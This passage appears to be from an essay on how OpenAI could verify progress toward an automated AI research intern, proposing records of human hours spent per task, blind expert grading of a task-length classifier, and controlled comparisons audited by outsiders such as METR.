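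For each task, OpenAI would also need to record how many hours people spent explaining it, stepping in, and checking and repairing the result. Most people would expect an automated intern to need two hours of a researcher's time on a three-day task, not two days. The present count treats a one-line reply the same as an afternoon of debugging, because both are counted as intervention.

Both records depend on the classifier, so experienced researchers should grade a random sample of the same sessions without seeing its results. They should also estimate how long each task would take a human. If the classifier labels a one-day task as a three-day one, OpenAI could appear to meet its definition because of that error.

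To show that the intern speeds up research, OpenAI would need a controlled comparison of teams with and without the current agents. An outsider could choose the sample and check the grading, as METR did with some of the evidence at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. OpenAI could withhold the content of its research tasks and still publish their lengths, their outcomes and the hours people spent on them.
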